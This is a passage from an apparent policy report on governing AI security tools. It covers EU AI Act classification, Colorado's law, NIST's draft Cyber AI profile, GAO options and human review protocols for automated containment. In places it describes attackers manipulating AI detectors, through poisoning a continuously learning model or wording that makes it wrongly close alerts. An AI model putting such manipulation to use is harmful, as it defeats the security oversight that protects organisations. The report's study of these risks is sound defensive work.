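The agent's own mistakes raise a harder question, because homes could lose water if it wrongly isolates the server that controls the pumps. Under the amended Act, a component can be a safety component because its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, even if safety is not its purpose. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* highlights this part of the definition. A new Article 6(1b) repeats the principle for AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

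A critic of the exclusion could argue that these provisions cover the isolation agent and that a recital cannot override an article. The vendor could answer that Article 6(1b) does not mention cybersecurity and limits another new paragraph, which excludes features for convenience and efficiency. The Commission's draft supports the vendor, but it appeared seven weeks before lawmakers adopted the final wording.

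The exclusion therefore seems fairly certain to cover a tool that protects office computers, but less certain to cover one that can shut down control equipment. A vendor could reduce the uncertainty by excluding such equipment from the product's intended purpose. Requiring an analyst's approval would make a mistaken shutdown less likely but would not change the tool's classification under the draft.

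The result may differ for hospitals because medical devices are regulated products, and cybersecurity systems may be in scope under the draft's chapter on those products. An AI component that protects a device from tampering might be high-risk, although one that monitors a power company's network for intruders is not.

### A tool that scores employees as insider threats

An insider threat comes from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who copies customer files before leaving for a competitor. Some tools look for such threats by giving each employee a risk score based on downloads, login times and other behavior.

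Annex III covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behavior of people in work-related relationships, or to make decisions about promotion and termination. A tool that scores employees fits this description closely, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the draft guidelines interpret the employment area broadly. The vendor cannot rely on Recital 55, which concerns only infrastructure, or on the exemption for minor tasks, because scoring a person's reliability from their data is profiling.

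The vendor would have a better argument for a tool that looks for hijacked accounts and shows analysts the unusual activity without rating the account's owner. An employer might still use those alerts to discipline staff. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The 2026 amendments require the original vendor to cooperate with the new provider, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. But the vendor does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. If the product documentation says so, the employer could have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

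The employment entry may also affect how a SOC checks its own reviewers, for example if a manager wants AI to identify analysts who approve whatever the model recommends. The European Commission's draft describes a similar case in recruitment, where a system looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. The draft treats this as profiling, so the exemption does not apply. A system that reports patterns in past decisions without rating individual staff is more likely to qualify.

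### A system that identifies people at a door

The biometrics entry in Annex III excludes systems that verify a claimed identity, such as a reader that compares an employee's face with the photo stored for their badge. A door sensor that searches all the staff photos to recognise an employee without a badge performs identification. However, the employee takes part knowingly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte list this kind of sensor as outside the high-risk area.

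If a camera scans everyone approaching the entrance and alerts guards to a dismissed employee, two people would have to confirm the match before a guard turned anyone away, because the camera identifies people without their active involvement. A site with a single night guard could comply only if a second reviewer was available remotely.

Rite Aid's cameras worked much the same way. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, two trained employees would have had to confirm each match before anyone confronted the customer. Other EU laws, especially those on data protection, might have prevented the company from using the cameras at all.

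Recital 54 contains another cybersecurity exclusion, for biometric systems intended solely to enable cybersecurity and personal data protection measures. A vendor might cite it for a camera outside a server room, but the argument would be weak if the camera were also used for ordinary building security.

Recital 54 matters more for biometrics that don't control physical access, such as security tools that recognize people by their typing rhythm. A tool that checks only whether the typist is the account's owner performs verification. SRD Rechtsanwälte list keystroke biometrics for identification as high-risk, which could cover a tool that compares an unknown typist against the whole workforce. But Recital 54 suggests that such a tool is excluded from the high-risk category if its sole aim is to catch intruders.

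### Whether cybersecurity tools should be excluded

The need for frequent updates is a stronger reason than speed to exclude cybersecurity tools from the high-risk category. Providers must assess a high-risk system before they sell it and again after a substantial modification, unless they planned for the change in the original assessment. Customers could be exposed to new attack methods while a provider repeated the assessment for a new model. Speed also matters, since an intruder can reach more machines while a reviewer reads the alert, but Article 14 would allow automatic containment as long as people could reverse and stop it.

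Many security decisions have no direct effect on people. Blocking a malicious file does not deny anyone a job or a loan, and requiring the same paperwork for every malware detector as for a hiring tool would do little to protect anyone's rights.

That defense does not work for account lockouts, and it does not account for the damage that decisions about machines can cause. The CrowdStrike outage, which came from a cybersecurity product, grounded flights. If an AI detector caused a similar outage by mistaking a system file for malware, its vendor could rely on Recital 55. The recital also covers false negatives, such as a missed attack on a water plant, which could cause the physical harm that the infrastructure entry is meant to prevent.

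The exclusion is also hard to monitor. A vendor that decides its product is purely for cybersecurity does not have to register it in an EU database, so outsiders may never learn of this decision. Vendors that use the Article 6(3) exemption, by contrast, must document their reasoning and register the system. The GDPR still protects some locked-out employees, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires digital products to be secure, but neither law specifically requires analysts to recheck alerts that AI has closed.

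On balance, the exclusion makes sense for tools that classify files and network traffic. It is harder to justify for automatic containment on systems that people's safety depends on. Many containment products can already reverse their actions, so a duty to provide an override would add little cost.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation on July 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 27. It postpones part of the Act, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to missing standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

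| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products and their safety components |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

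Private companies may have longer to comply than the table indicates. For a system already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of an insider-threat tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the high-risk duties, provided the design does not change. Security vendors retrain their models often, so their duties depend heavily on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

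Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. Employees scored by these tools have the opposite reason to object, because they must wait longer for the Act's protections.

### European standards and ISO/IEC 42001

Article 14 sets goals for oversight without explaining how to test whether a product meets them. European technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. If a company follows a harmonized standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers.

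The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, including the one planned for logging, transparency and human oversight. The new legal dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if that standard is late again.

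Companies can already obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organization governs its AI. An auditor checks whether the organization has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, monitors the results and corrects problems. The standard lists 38 controls, including one on event logs. An organization may leave out controls it considers unnecessary, but it must justify this in a statement of applicability.

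A certificate is useful evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks and that an outsider has examined the process. It does not show how many attacks the vendor's model misses or whether analysts review its verdicts. Uber also had a written review protocol but could not prove that staff followed it. The certificate may cover only one product or department, so a buyer should check its scope and the statement of applicability.

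ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The standard is not one of the Act's harmonized standards, and the European standards bodies wrote a separate one for quality management.

### Colorado's broader exclusion

Colorado's new law on automated decisions has a wider exclusion for cybersecurity, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on April 27 while a legal challenge was pending. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, and Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the 2024 law will never take effect.

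The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) appears to postpone the repeal of the 2024 law until January 1, which could leave that law formally in place for the second half of 2026. This matters little in practice while the court order stands. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warn that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start of the new law.

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, lending and insurance. After an unfavorable decision, a person can request meaningful human review, which the company must provide if it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". This is stricter on automation bias than the EU's Article 14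 because it covers what reviewers do rather than what they are aware of.

These requirements largely do not apply to security tools. The law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes anti-malware, anti-virus and firewalls, and its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity or fraud prevention. The 2024 law also excluded cybersecurity technology, unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new cybersecurity exclusion has no such condition.

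Colorado law differs most clearly from EU law on the insider-threat tool, which would probably be high-risk in the EU. In Colorado, an employer could argue that scoring staff and acting on the scores are cybersecurity activities, while a dismissed employee could reply that a dismissal is an employment decision, whatever software prompted it. It is unclear from the text where the cybersecurity activity ends, though the attorney general may issue rules to clarify the law. The fraud-prevention exclusion would create a similar obstacle for a driver whose account a company closed for suspected fraud, as Uber did.

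Where the Colorado law applies, companies must keep records for at least three years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection still apply, and a company cannot defend itself under them by pointing out that software influenced the decision.

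## The NIST profile and the GAO options: United States guidance on AI in cyber defense

Two recent, nonbinding US federal documents cover the security tools that the EU AI Act and Colorado's new law mostly leave out. In December 2025, NIST published a draft on managing AI in cybersecurity, with advice on when people should check what the AI does. In November 2026, GAO set out 16 options for policymakers, including requiring a person to authorize any consequential action that an AI tool initiates. However, attackers also use AI and may move faster than anyone can approve a response.

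### The Cybersecurity Framework and its profiles

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is voluntary guidance for managing cybersecurity risk. Version 2.0 lists 106 desired outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Organizations choose how to achieve these outcomes. Each outcome has a code. For example, RS.MA-04, in the incident management part of Respond, is the outcome that the organization escalates incidents when necessary.

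A community profile adapts the framework to a particular setting by ranking the outcomes and adding advice. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST IR 8596, is a draft profile for AI. More than 6,500 people contributed through a NIST "community of interest", according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025).

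The draft NIST profile has three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organization's own AI systems, including models, agents, prompts and data. Defend covers using AI for cybersecurity work, such as sorting alerts or suggesting a response to an attack. Thwart covers attacks in which the intruder uses AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails. An AI triage agent belongs under Defend because it sorts alerts, and under Secure because an intruder could tamper with it.

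For each focus area, every outcome has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Megas and colleagues call this ranking subjective and warn that "foundational" does not mean low priority. The number applies to the whole outcome, so a 1 does not necessarily mean that the advice on human review beside it is urgent.

### What NIST recommends for AI-enabled defense

The Defend advice repeatedly covers human review, confidence thresholds, responsibility and guardrails (limits on what an AI system may do or produce).

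| Subcategory | Priority for Defend | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-02 | 2 | Understand the AI's strengths and limits, to balance required human oversight with automation |
| GV.OC-05 | 2 | Use human checks and confidence thresholds to judge whether an output is reliable enough to act on |
| GV.RR-01 | 1 | Identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defense actions and policies |
| GV.RR-02 | 1 | Assign responsibility for AI-driven actions such as automated blocking |
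| GV.PO-01 | 1 | Write rules on guardrails, transparency and human review, so that people catch false positives and false negatives before making risk decisions |
| PR.AT-01 | 1 | Train analysts to monitor agents and to spot invented, biased or manipulated outputs before acting |
| PR.PS-04 | 1 | Have people confirm what AI finds in the logs |
| PR.IR-01 | 2 | Put human approval or policy-based checks in front of AI-initiated network changes and use of privileges |
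| DE.AE-02 | 2 | Supplement AI defense actions with human review when analyzing suspicious events |
| DE.AE-04 | 1 | Have people check AI estimates of an incident's scope against known facts |
| DE.AE-06 | 2 | Share AI findings with their context and confidence scores |
| RS.MA-02 | 1 | Include human review and validation when triaging incident reports |
| RS.MA-04 | 2 | Flag incidents that the AI misclassifies and escalate them to analysts |
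| RS.CO-02 | 3 | Decide which incident notifications AI may send alone and which a person must review first |

The draft's general advice for GV.RR-02 is that "a human is assigned responsibility for the actions of an AI system," but it leaves the organization to choose that person. If a tool isolates machines without human approval, the analyst on shift is a poor choice because that analyst had no chance to stop it. The manager who switched on automatic isolation, or the executive who approved the policy, had more control over the result. The draft also recommends giving each defense agent its own traceable identity and credentials, so that logs can distinguish the agent's actions from an analyst's.

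The word "or" weakens the approval advice in PR.IR-01 because it allows a policy-based check in place of human approval. That check can be another program that compares the proposed change with written rules, such as a ban on disconnecting the payroll server, so an organization could follow the advice without anyone looking at its network changes. In the Thwart column for RS.MA-04, Megas and colleagues also recommend automated actions such as blocking or isolating systems. An organization could therefore cite the draft in support of automatic containment as well as human approval.

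The draft gives few details about what a review should involve. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft, like the framework, offers references rather than specific instructions. The EU's Court of Justice went further for air passengers by requiring objective review criteria. NIST is separately developing sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents, and these controls should be closer to instructions. In the meantime, Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, advise organizations to start adding guardrails and human checks to AI-assisted tools.

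A confidence threshold, as in GV.OC-05, is useful only if the tool's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a tool reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 verdicts, but only 800 are right. An organization that acts on all of them will make 200 mistakes when it expected about 50. To set a sensible threshold, the organization has to compare the tool's past scores with what investigators later found, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

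### Measuring the AI and switching it off

For GV.OV-03, Megas and colleagues recommend measuring precision, recall (the share of real attacks that the tool catches) and how often people override the AI. They also warn that the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R), can obscure the results.

Two detectors can have the same F1 score but make very different errors, and an organization that looked only at F1 would miss the difference. In a hypothetical example, detector A has 95% precision and 60% recall, while detector B has 60% precision and 95% recall. Both have an F1 score of about 0.74. For every 100 real attacks, A misses 40 and raises about 3 false alarms, while B misses 5 and raises about 63. A SOC that lets the tool isolate machines by itself might prefer A, and one that uses it only to decide what analysts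 read might prefer B.

The draft treats a high override rate as a reason to improve the system (ID.IM-03). A very low rate also deserves attention, since it could mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers have stopped disagreeing with it.

Analysts' corrections can become a weakness. Under GV.SC-01, the draft describes a detection model that keeps learning from daily activity. An intruder finds a way to trigger its alarm without disrupting the network, and does so repeatedly. The model may learn to treat these alarms as false and stop raising them, which lets the intruder use the same behavior in a real attack. If the model learns from analysts' verdicts, analysts who correctly close each alarm as harmless could speed this up. Megas and colleagues recommend either ruling out such continuous training or validating the data. The EU's Court of Justice barred self-learning criteria for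 screening passengers mainly to protect people's rights, but this example gives a security reason for having a person approve changes to a model.

The NIST profile also recommends that organizations define in advance when to disable an AI tool's autonomy (ID.RA-06) and what should trigger a rollback of an AI component (RS.MA-05). Incident plans should cover how to disable that autonomy, examine the model's logs and restore a validated version (ID.IM-04). These decisions are hard to make well for the first time during an attack, when the tool may be misbehaving but also blocking the intruder.

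To reconstruct a decision, the organization needs the system's logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains (RS.AN-07). It should also keep versions of the model's settings, prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules (PR.PS-01). Without those versions, an investigator could see that the tool closed an alert at 80% confidence but not whether the threshold at the time was 75% or 90%.

### From Cyber AI Profile to Cyber SI Profile

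Megas and colleagues asked readers whether the draft's advice matched existing practice, which gaps remained, and whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use than long printed tables. They accepted comments until January 30, 2026, and NIST held a workshop on the draft on January 14.

Only a summary of the results is public. In a presentation on the project, NIST lists human-in-the-loop (human involvement in automated decisions) among the themes of its first workshop in April 2025. It reports that participants in the January 2026 workshop helped refine the profile's direction and content, and gave their views on putting it into practice. The written comments informed further work and raised topics for more discussion. The summary does not show whether commenters wanted stricter human review or more freedom to automate.

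NIST held three more online sessions in April and May 2026, on changes to the profile's elements, additional technical content and usability. It has since renamed the project to use the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and no draft later than the one from December 2025.

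### GAO's 16 options

GAO published its technology assessment, GAO-27-108458, on November 20, 2026. For the assessment, GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multiday meeting of experts. The assessment's options fall under four policy goals.

| Policy goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Address gaps in guidance and practices | Harmonize cybersecurity requirements; improve the sharing of threat information; close gaps in AI-related privacy risks; apply fundamental security practices better |
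| Address research gaps | Expand research on safe adoption of AI for cybersecurity; support research on identity management for AI agents; expand AI testing environments |
| Govern AI tools throughout their life | Establish a deterministic fallback for critical functions; require human authorization for consequential AI-initiated actions; take a risk-based approach to buying AI products; validate outputs before and during deployment; evaluate whether tools add value; create a senior role to manage privacy risks; restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions pending certification |
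| Strengthen the workforce | Sustain skills in current security practices; build AI expertise |

Human authorization, validation, certification and a fallback are most relevant to who is accountable for an AI security decision. They address different failures, so adopting one does not remove the need for the others.

Requiring human authorization is a form of prior approval. It can stop a wrong action before it takes effect, and it records who agreed to the action. It also takes staff time, and the example of Rite Aid's employees showed that a person's approval is worth little when they have poor information. The effect of the requirement depends largely on which actions count as consequential. Isolating the server that controls a city's water pumps clearly counts. Closing an alert might not count under a narrow rule because it changes nothing on the network, even though it could mean missing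 an attack.

Validation assesses the tool's overall performance. Testing before deployment can show that a model is too inaccurate to use, and testing during deployment can show that it has deteriorated or that attackers have changed their methods. But testing will not stop a particular mistaken lockout. Validation is also difficult in practice because, as GAO reports, there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense.

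An organization can still run its own tests. It could give the model past incidents with known outcomes, or stage harmless simulated attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the model closes. Simulated attacks are especially useful because they can reveal false negatives without analysts having to read thousands of closed alerts, but they only cover methods the testers think of.

The most demanding of these options would bar autonomous, nondeterministic AI from consequential functions until it was certified. The lack of agreed evaluation criteria is a bigger problem for this option than for the others, because certifiers would have no accepted standard to apply. A restriction intended to be temporary could then last for years. Policymakers would also have to decide whether a certificate remained valid after the vendor retrained the model, much as European regulators must decide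 when retraining counts as a significant change.

The restriction would not necessarily rule out automation. GAO defines deterministic AI as models designed to follow strict rules with predictable outputs. A fixed playbook that isolates any machine where a scanner finds known malware could presumably keep running.

### The deterministic fallback

GAO uses "fallback" to mean an alternative that an organization defines in advance, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures. It lets the organization continue a critical security function if the AI becomes unavailable, fails or produces results inconsistent with its intended use.

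Suppose a SOC's triage agent starts closing alerts it should escalate. The SOC could turn off the agent's ability to close alerts and return to a simpler rule, such as sending every alert about an administrator's account to an analyst. The rule would create more work and miss subtle attacks, but staff would know exactly which alerts they would get.

The NIST draft includes a related measure, automatic failover to a trusted earlier version of the model (PR.IR-03). This restores service quickly, but Megas and colleagues note under Secure that earlier versions may have the same flaw. If an intruder has found wording that makes the current model wrongly close an alert, the same wording may work on last month's version. A rule-based tool or a manual procedure is less likely to have that flaw.

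Predictable tools can still fail badly, as CrowdStrike's sensor did. Attackers can also study fixed rules, and a rule that always gives the same answer is easier to test malicious code against. According to GAO, investigators found in June 2026 that an attacker had used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways of avoiding detection.

The organization also has to notice when it needs the fallback. An outage is obvious, but a model that has begun to miss attacks may make it look as if fewer are occurring. The triggers therefore need to be based on measurements, such as a fall in the share of simulated attacks the model catches. A manual fallback also needs people who can still do the work, so this option is directly tied to GAO's option on sustaining current skills. If analysts have not investigated a login without AI for two years, written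 procedures may not be enough.

### The force of the two documents

An organization can ignore the NIST profile without breaking any law, or adopt it and change the priorities to suit its own risks. Federal agencies may use the profile's ideas before NIST finishes the document, but Megas and colleagues caution that significant changes are possible.

After a wrongful lockout or a missed intrusion, a claimant might cite the profile as evidence of what a careful organization does, but it is weak evidence because it is a preliminary draft. The company might even cite the profile in its own defense, since superficial checking could appear to satisfy advice as general as "include human review."

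GAO describes its options as "a menu of alternatives" and does not recommend any particular one. The policymakers it addresses include legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and industry. Congress could make human authorization a legal duty, an agency could require it in a purchasing contract, or a company could adopt it on its own. Neither document by itself gives a person locked out by an AI tool the right to a review.

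### Whether human approval is too slow

The case against prior approval is fairly strong. In 2026, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, convened experts on AI and cybersecurity. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that attackers can use AI to scout targets, find vulnerabilities and deceive victims in fewer steps and less time. Defenders find it harder to speed up validating alerts, coordinating responses and installing fixes. The experts expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, although it may eventually put defenders in a stronger position.

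Speed and volume are separate problems. More analysts can handle more requests, but they cannot reduce the time one person needs to understand a case. Suppose two analysts each take five minutes to approve or reject a containment action. Together they can decide 24 cases an hour. If an AI-driven attack generates 30 requests an hour, the queue grows by six every hour, and after an eight-hour shift 48 requests are waiting. Hiring a third analyst would clear the queue but would not help if the intruder needed only two minutes. (The cost of waiting in a single case comes up with the ISC2 guidance.)

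The National Academies also warn that without AI-enabled defenses, critical infrastructure would be exposed to autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders could not handle. This is a good argument for using AI in defense, but not for letting it carry out every action without approval. A tool can detect, investigate and prepare a response at machine speed and still require a person's approval before shutting down a power company's control system.

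Defensive work is also hard to speed up, according to the National Academies, partly because people must do it carefully to avoid unintended consequences. Removing the approval step saves time but does not remove the risk of those consequences. Generative AI has no clear guarantees about its behavior, and with agents, an error or an attacker's manipulation can spread through an automated workflow. An intruder who understands a containment tool might fake signs of infection on important servers so that the defender's own software takes them offline.

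GAO gives two examples of attacks that used AI, and faster approval of containment would not obviously have prevented either. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Stronger passwords and a second step would have been a more reliable defense than rapid isolation afterward. In the other example, the attacker with the malware lab was trying to avoid detection, and a SOC cannot approve a response to an attack it has not detected. Two examples do not show what most attacks are like, but they do illustrate that approval is only one source of delay.

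Megas and colleagues describe how some security teams are experimenting with AI agents that check one another's work. This could catch some mistakes without slowing the response. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading log, they may well make the same error, which makes a second agent a less convincing replacement for a person.

Leaders can also save time by approving some actions before an attack. They could authorize a tool to isolate up to ten office laptops when specified signs of ransomware appear, and require an analyst's approval for servers or more laptops. This fits the draft's advice that leaders approve AI-driven actions and policies, and it identifies someone who must answer for the rule. But nobody reviews each case before the tool acts, so a harmless laptop can still go offline. Prompt review afterward would limit the damage, because staff can reconnect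 a laptop quickly.

The objection about speed is therefore most persuasive for actions that are narrow, urgent and easy to undo. It is much weaker for actions that could stop a hospital or a water supply, where a mistaken response might do as much harm as the attack. For those systems, an organization could let the tool immediately take a smaller step, such as blocking one suspicious connection, while a person decides whether to disconnect the server.

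## The ISC2 guidance: how a manual review protocol is built

An organization that follows NIST's advice to include human review still has to decide which actions need it, who performs it and what happens if nobody responds. ISC2, an international nonprofit association for cybersecurity professionals, addressed these questions in its July 2026 paper, *Making Automated Security Decisions Defensible*. ISC2 is best known for its CISSP certification and has more than 265,000 certified members and associates, according to *ISC2*, a 2026 profile by the Australian Cyber Conference.

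### What ISC2's members reported

The paper grew out of a workshop that ISC2 held with members in May 2026. Only members can get the full text, so the details here come from ISC2's public summary. Almost all the participants had experienced negative outcomes from a decision by their security AI, but hardly any could honestly claim that their processes were fully documented and defensible.

The summary does not give the number of participants, and a "negative outcome" could be anything from a quarantined file to a major outage. People who have had trouble with AI may be more likely to attend such a workshop. The findings are good evidence that practitioners know the problem, but they are little help in estimating how often AI decisions go wrong.

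ISC2 sorts its advice into six areas:

- governance and accountability, which organizations often assume rather than define
- documentation and auditability
- the boundary between decisions AI may make and those that need a person
- "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff adopt without telling the IT or security team
- threat modeling, or working out how an attacker might exploit the system
- ethical decision-making

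The steps below are not ISC2's own. They fill in these areas with documented practice from security companies, universities and government agencies.

### Listing and ranking the actions

A SOC can start its list of actions from its suppliers' documentation. Sophos, which monitors and defends customers' networks as a service, publishes a list of actions its staff may take, such as isolating a computer, deleting a file, disabling an account, forcing a password reset or removing a delivered email from mailboxes. The SOC should add any shadow AI it finds, as well as verdicts such as closing an alert, even though the growing risk, according to ISC2's summary, is harmful actions rather than missed alerts.

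The next step is to rank the actions by how easily staff can reverse them, how many systems they reach and how they affect people. Many of the actions on Sophos's list come in pairs, such as "isolate" and "un-isolate", but deleting a file has no counterpart. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* (2026) requires automated actions to be reversible, so an agent that can disable an account must also be able to re-enable it quickly and safely.

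An organization can sometimes make an action reversible instead of restricting it. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, writing for the training organization SANS, gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. If the agent quarantines emails instead of permanently deleting them, an administrator can restore any legitimate message it removes by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

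This table is an illustration of how a company might rank a few actions.

| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Reach and effect on people | Starting form of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email | Yes | A few recipients, who may miss something urgent | After the fact |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, but the lost work time is gone | One employee | After the fact, but promptly |
| Disable an account | Yes, but others may already suspect the employee | One person, who may lose pay | After the fact, with a call to the employee |
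| Isolate a payment server | Yes, but the lost sales are gone | Every customer | Prior approval |
| Delete a file permanently | Only from a backup | Depends on the file | Prior approval |
| Close an alert | Yes, if someone notices the mistake | Possibly the whole network | Sampling, with full review of risky groups |

The company can also limit how many computers an automated action affects. It might let a tool isolate 20 computers an hour and require approval for any more. If the tool wrongly flagged a Windows system file as malware, it would disconnect 20 computers instead of 5,000 before someone looked at the problem. Fast-moving ransomware could require more isolations than the cap allows, so an analyst has to be available to raise it.

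A blunter way to limit automated response is to exclude important machines from it. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can exclude particular users, devices and IP addresses, but recommends against it because exclusions weaken protection against serious attacks. Excluding a group of devices also affects automated investigation, so the SOC may lose some of the evidence it would need to respond manually.

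### Naming an owner

Each action needs an accountable person. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table with one row for each security workflow. Each row records the AI's level of autonomy, the accountable person, the point at which someone can approve or reverse the action, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision.

Without such a record, everyone may think someone else is responsible. In *AI Governance in the SOC*, Camilotti describes boards that believe the chief information security officer (CISO) owns the risk, while the CISO believes the legal department covered it when reviewing the vendor's contract. Camilotti suggests asking who made the decision, who can explain it and who is liable if an AI tool isolates a critical system at 2 a.m. on a Sunday because of a false positive.

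The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance for the people who run these tools, recommends appointing an accountable "System Owner" from the team that maintains the platform to authorize changes to it. It also recommends that legal or compliance experts examine the consequences of automated responses, and that developers work out how those responses might affect the organization's own software.

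A procedure can also give authority to a group. The University of Glasgow's *Guidelines and procedures for blocking network access* allows IT Services staff to judge how serious and immediate a threat is, and requires them to act proportionately. This makes clear who may act at short notice, but the university still needs a named person to answer for the procedure.

### Deciding when prior approval pays

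Like the framework by Mohsin and colleagues, Zeltser's matrix has five levels of autonomy. In Zeltser's view, the biggest jump in authority is from Supervised, where a person approves each action, to Conditional, where the AI acts within set limits and people handle exceptions.

A simple formula can help with that choice. It is an illustration, not an established standard. Prior approval pays when

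(1 − p)·q·C > p·D + R

where p is the chance that the AI is right, q is the share of wrong actions the reviewer stops, C is the cost of a wrong action, D is the damage an attack does while the SOC waits for approval, and R is the cost of the review. The left side is the expected saving from stopping mistakes. The right side is the expected cost of delaying correct actions, plus the reviewer's time.

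Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer stops 80% of wrong actions, waiting costs $10,000 and a review costs $50. Wrongly isolating a payment server costs $200,000, and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500. The first two rows of the table use these numbers, and each of the other rows changes one assumption about the server.

| Case | Expected saving | Expected cost | Does approval pay? |
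|---|---|---|---|
| Payment server | $16,000 | $9,050 | Yes |
| Laptop | $40 | $9,050 | No |
| Server, AI right 99% of the time | $1,600 | $9,950 | No |
| Server, reviewer stops only 20% of wrong actions | $4,000 | $9,050 | No |
| Server, reviewer also blocks 5% of correct actions | $16,000 | $18,050 | No |

With the original numbers, requiring approval saves money once a wrong action costs more than about $113,000. The threshold is higher if the AI is more accurate or the reviewer is less attentive. Trials described later measure how well reviewers perform, but a company should not assume its own reviewers will reach 80% without testing them.

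The last row covers reviewers who reject actions they should have approved. These rejections add p·b·E to the right side, where b is the share of correct actions they block and E is the extra damage from the attack continuing. If E is $200,000, blocking 5% of correct actions adds $9,000, which is enough to reverse the result for the server. A reviewer who rejects anything doubtful may therefore stop many mistakes and still leave the company worse off.

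The value of p has to fit the specific action. A tool could be right 99% of the time on laptops but much less often on servers, where administrators' normal work can look like an attack. The formula also measures only average financial cost. A company that could not survive one very expensive outage may want to require human approval even when that raises the expected cost, and a law such as the GDPR's Article 22 may require real human involvement regardless of the formula's result.

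### Giving the reviewer evidence

A security analyst who sees only "isolate server: approve or reject" is as poorly informed as Rite Aid's employees were. The approval request should link to the original log records, list the evidence for and against an attack, and show what the action would interrupt. It should also offer a less drastic action if one exists.

Some products already let analysts make the decision where they review the evidence. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* explains that analysts can approve or reject an action while reviewing the incident or from a separate list of pending actions. The list is quicker to work through, but it also makes it easier to approve a whole page of actions without opening any of the cases.

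Reviewers may need to collect new evidence too. Before Berkeley Lab blocks a risky computer, its security team runs additional scans to assess the severity and notifies the owner when practical, although some cases require an immediate block. According to the Australian guidance, security teams also need the authority to ask people about their behavior on the network. An analyst who isn't allowed to call a senior executive about an odd login has little evidence beyond the software's output.

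In May 2026 ISC2 published an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Real Consequence*, based on input from 10 professionals. The paper uses the term "Judgment Gap" for people's tendency to follow AI unquestioningly instead of validating its output (ISC2, 2026). One way to counter this is to have analysts write down their own conclusion before they see the model's. This takes extra time, so it suits decisions about isolating servers better than decisions about phishing emails.

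### Time limits and defaults

The damage from waiting depends on how long the reviewer takes. If an attack costs $1,000 for every minute of delay, the $10,000 in the example corresponds to a ten-minute response. Requiring approval for the payment server would cost more than it saves if the response took longer than about 18 minutes. A company whose on-call analyst usually needs half an hour at night might require approval during the day and let the tool act on its own after hours.

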